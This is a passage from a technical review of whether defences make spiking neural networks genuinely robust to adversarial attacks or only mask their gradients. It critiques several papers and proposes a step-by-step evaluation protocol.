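The gradient attacks on the SNN, which use the ensemble of 19 backward functions, leave it with lower accuracy than the Square Attack does, so the warning sign seen on Lun and colleagues' hardened network is absent here. The accuracy gap between Auto-PGD and 5,000 queries of the Square Attack is also similar for the two networks, at 15 points for the SNN and 13 for the ANN. If attacks using the surrogates were missing many adversarial examples, the SNN's gap should be much smaller, or reversed.

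This supports the claim that the SNN is robust, but not that spikes make it more robust than an ANN. The SNN leads under the Square Attack only at 5,000 queries. In a second pair of networks, with connections removed unevenly across layers, the SNN has a similar lead at that number of queries, 42.2% to 37.0%. Under white-box attack, the ANN is well ahead at smaller bounds. Its accuracy under Auto-PGD at 2/255 is 79.5%, against 62.6% for the SNN, although the SNN's attacker could try 19 backward functions. The SNN also received 80 more epochs of adversarial training after conversion, which may explain its lead at 5,000 queries.

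The Square Attack could also be slower on SNNs for a reason unrelated to robustness. It keeps only changes that shrink the correct class's lead, but some changes to an SNN's input don't alter any spikes and so provide no information to guide the search. A gradient-free attack avoids the surrogate gradient but still encounters flat regions of the loss.

Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, argue that some SNNs are robust without any defence. Their undefended SEW-ResNet50 kept 40.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 22.71% for a network hardened with SNN-RAT. However, its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 73.34% compared with 92.69%. They attribute the robustness to gradient sparsity, where many entries of the gradient are exactly zero.

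To test this, they replaced max pooling, which passes on the largest value in each small window, with average pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole window. In a SEW-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 34.33% to 25.72%, while clean accuracy rose from 73.78% to 75.76%. The pattern held for all three network depths and all three datasets they tried. They explain the rise in clean accuracy by saying that gradients for the pixels and early weights travel back along the same path, so zeros on that path hinder learning as well as attacks. Their formula for the size of this effect is unreliable because they derive it by dividing one upper bound by another.

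Fewer zeros in the gradient would help an attacker even if the network were no easier to fool, so masking could explain the pooling result equally well. Max pooling can cause masking when the values in the window are spikes. If all of them are 0, changing any one to 1 would change the output to 1, but software such as PyTorch, which Luu and Luu used, sends the gradient to just one of the tied values. An attacker could keep max pooling in the forward pass and use average pooling's gradient in the backward pass. Luu and Luu instead trained new networks with average pooling, which changed the forward pass too.

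Their input encoding is another possible source of masking. Phase coding represents a pixel's brightness through spikes that carry weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, like the digits of a binary number. When an 8-bit pixel goes from 127 to 128, all eight digits change. The attacker therefore needs an assumed gradient for the encoder as well as for the neurons, and the paper doesn't specify which one.

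Luu and Luu check for gradient masking by testing whether the gradient's size stays stable from layer to layer. Stability makes exploding or vanishing gradients less likely, but it doesn't show whether the gradient points in a useful direction. They ran only FGSM and PGD, and they acknowledge that masked gradients may have influenced their benchmark results. They call for stronger attacks on networks whose gradients are so sparse that conventional attacks become ineffective, and these networks need a gradient-free test because gradient attacks fail on them.

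In work on a spiking network that detects objects in images, Kang and Baek (2026) use transfer tests, in which they try its adversarial examples on other networks, to argue that its gradients are informative. Transfer is reasonable evidence that a gradient carries some information, since arbitrary small changes would rarely fool a second network. But transfer tests don't measure how many adversarial examples the gradient misses.

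### Moving potentials away from the threshold

Some defences deliberately keep membrane potentials away from the threshold. This could make a network harder to fool, because a neuron near its threshold needs only a small change in input to change its output. But surrogate gradients are largest near the threshold and small or zero far from it, so these defences also shrink or remove the gradient that an attacker would follow.

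In a single neuron, one of the two effects can occur without the other. Suppose the neuron's potential minus its threshold is k · (x − x₀), where x is a pixel's brightness, x₀ is the brightness at which the neuron fires, and k is the weight. The pixel starts at 0.47, and the attacker may raise it by 8/255, to about 0.501. The attack uses a triangular surrogate with a half-width of 1.

| Neuron | k | x₀ | Distance from threshold | Surrogate | After the attacker's largest move |
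|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Fires |
| Larger weight | 40 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0 | Fires |
| Higher firing point | 10 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0 | Silent |

Both changes move the potential to a distance of 1.2 from the firing point and reduce the surrogate to zero. Raising the firing point makes the neuron robust to this attacker, but increasing the weight leaves it exactly as easy to fire and only hides this from the attacker. An attacker who doubles the surrogate's half-width gets a value of 0.2 for both modified neurons and will succeed against the one with the larger weight.

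*MPD-SGR* penalises potentials that fall within the surrogate's range. It treats the potentials in each channel as normally distributed, with mean μ measured from the threshold and standard deviation σ. For a surrogate of half-width γ, the share of potentials that receive a gradient is

Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adds the average of Ω over layers, channels and timesteps to the loss, multiplied by a small coefficient of about 0.05.

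The penalty doesn't distinguish between the two modified neurons in the table. With γ = 1, a channel with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an Ω of 50%. If training doubles every neuron's distance from the threshold, the mean becomes −2 and the standard deviation 1, and Ω drops to 16%. In a network with one timestep, that doubling can leave every spike unchanged. In the paper's measurements, training with the penalty lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. Larger weights would produce this wider spread, although the measurements don't prove that they are the cause.

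On CIFAR-10, the penalty raises a VGG-11's accuracy under seven-step PGD from 0.88% to 20.55% without adversarial training. With adversarial training, accuracy reaches 33.38%, compared with 22.95% for SNN-RAT. These white-box attacks use surrogate gradients, so the results don't show whether the penalty makes the network more robust or only masks its gradients. The paper also reports attacks that use BPTR, which computes gradients through firing rates. Which method gives the stronger attack depends on the network. With four timesteps, FGSM lowers a WideResNet-16's accuracy to 38.18% using BPTR and 45.82% using surrogate gradients, but it lowers a VGG-11's accuracy to 47.61% using BPTR and 42.12% using surrogate gradients.

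*MPD-SGR* reports that its networks pass all five of the checks by Athalye and colleagues. Its black-box test uses examples from a separate SNN with the same architecture, trained without the regularisation penalty. These examples fool the network less often than white-box attacks do, and the penalty improves accuracy against them by about as much as it does against white-box attacks. This is some evidence that the gain in robustness is real, because transferred examples don't depend on the target's surrogate gradient. But the examples may transfer less well to a network trained with the penalty because it has less in common with the substitute. Transfer is also a weaker test than a black-box attack that searches the target directly, like the one that exposed the weakness of Lun and colleagues' network.

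The paper's only attacks without gradients add random noise. A CIFAR-100 network with the penalty keeps 64.21% accuracy under uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, which is more than three times the usual adversarial bound. A network with an earlier weight regularisation keeps 49.86% under the same noise. Masking alone could not produce this gain, so the penalty must have changed how the network responds to its input. But random changes mostly cancel, so the result doesn't show how the network responds to adversarial changes.

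Threshold-guarding optimisation, from *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, penalises each potential V by the amount it falls inside a margin δ around the threshold θ:

max(0, δ − |V − θ|)

The weight on this penalty starts at zero and grows during training, because a large initial weight prevents the network from learning well. Some neurons have to stay near their thresholds for the network to perform the task, so the method also makes firing probabilistic to protect them.

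Part of the paper's argument concerns how noise affects the forward pass. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to a neuron's potential, the chance that the neuron's output flips is Φ(−d/σ), where d is the potential's distance from the threshold. This chance is 16% when d = σ and 2.3% when d = 2σ. But the calculation holds σ fixed. When the noise comes from the image, doubling the neuron's weights doubles both d and σ, so the chance of a flip doesn't change.

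The rest of the argument is that an attack's maximum effect grows with the size of the network's gradient, so having fewer neurons near the threshold lowers that maximum. *MPD-SGR* makes a similar argument. Both start from an approximation for smooth functions, in which the gradient accounts for most of the effect of a small input change and a remainder term covers the rest. An SNN's exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the remainder accounts for the entire effect. Using the surrogate gradient instead would describe the smoothed network with fictitious spikes, not the network under attack.

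The attacks the paper describes are FGSM, PGD with one or more starting points, and Auto-PGD. All of them follow a gradient, and the penalty acts directly on that gradient. If the neurons still fire at random during the attack, the attacker also has to average gradients over several runs, as with Poisson encoding.

### A test that separates the explanations

An evaluator who has the weights could distinguish hardening from masking with tests that mostly exist already:

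1. **Make a control with known masking.** Take the undefended SNN and multiply all weights, biases and thresholds in its hidden layers by four. Every potential is now four times as far from its threshold, but every neuron fires exactly as before, so the adversarial examples are the same. If an attack succeeds less often on this copy, the loss is due entirely to masking.
2. **Fit the surrogate to the defended network.** Try several shapes, with widths from the training value to several times the typical distance from the threshold, set separately for each layer. Include an adaptive method such as ASSG. Use hundreds of iterations and several starting points, and count an image as fooled if any run fools it.
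3. **Run the Square Attack and RayS on the same images.** Plot success against the number of queries, and continue until it levels off.
4. **Compare the results image by image.** Images that only the gradient-free attacks fool give a minimum for masking. For these, move the successful perturbation part of the way back towards the original and restart the gradient attack from there. If it still fails, the surrogate is uninformative even close to a known adversarial example.
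5. **Raise the bound to 0.5.** On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy can't exceed chance. An attack that leaves it higher is not working properly.

The evaluator should run steps 2 to 5 on the undefended network as well. If the defence hardens the network, attack success should fall with the fitted surrogates and the gradient-free attacks as well as with the training surrogate. If it only masks the gradient, attack success should fall with the training surrogate but return to the undefended level once the surrogate is wide enough. *MPD-SGR* may well do both, given its results with random noise. In that case the evaluator should report the accuracy that remains after combining all the attacks.

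That figure is still an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. A lower limit requires a proof that no change within the bound alters the prediction. Lun and colleagues point to two methods for this that researchers have extended from ANNs to SNNs. Interval bound propagation tracks the range of values each neuron can take, while randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the most common prediction.
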